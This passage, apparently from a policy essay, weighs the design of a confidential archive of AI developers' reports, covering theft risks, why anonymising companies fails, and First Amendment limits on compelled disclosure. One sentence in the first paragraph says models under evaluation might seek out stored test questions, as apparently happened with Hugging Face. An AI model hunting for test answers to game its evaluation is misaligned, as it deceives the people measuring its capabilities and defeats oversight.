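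The archive would attract thieves. In 2015 hackers based in China breached the US government's personnel office and exposed 22.1 million records. A spy could use a list of which models are most dangerous without safeguards to choose which weights to steal. An archive that stored current test questions might even attract the models under evaluation, as Hugging Face apparently did. The best protection is to collect less. The archive does not need model weights or source code, and it could keep hardware addresses and live test questions in a separate system. These security measures would slow researchers down, because they would have to use approved software, wait for staff to check their results and ask permission to bring in other data.

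Removing company names would not protect developers much, because a record of a run of 1.04 × 10^26 operations that ended in March would be easy to match with a model released in June. Statistical agencies often withhold a figure unless at least three firms contributed to it, since with only two, each could work out the other's. Under that rule, six developers would form at most two groups, so researchers could hardly compare companies. It would be better to let vetted researchers see the names and to punish anyone who leaked them. Wei and Heim found that most mandatory systems for companies are open or confidential, not anonymous, so keeping named records would be normal. Researchers might still have to leave a finding out of a publication because readers could guess which company it concerned.

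American developers could also argue that a reporting duty violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Since the Supreme Court decided *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* in 1985, courts have been more willing to accept rules that make businesses disclose plain facts about what they sell than rules that demand opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled against part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

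A requirement to report dates, numbers of operations and test scores is probably easier to defend legally than a requirement to write an essay on whether a model threatens humanity, and a confidential report is probably easier to defend than a public one. Lawmakers could reduce the legal risk by requiring only facts and making the developer's own assessment optional. Researchers would lose some of the most informative material, because a developer's engineers may suspect a danger long before any test can measure it.
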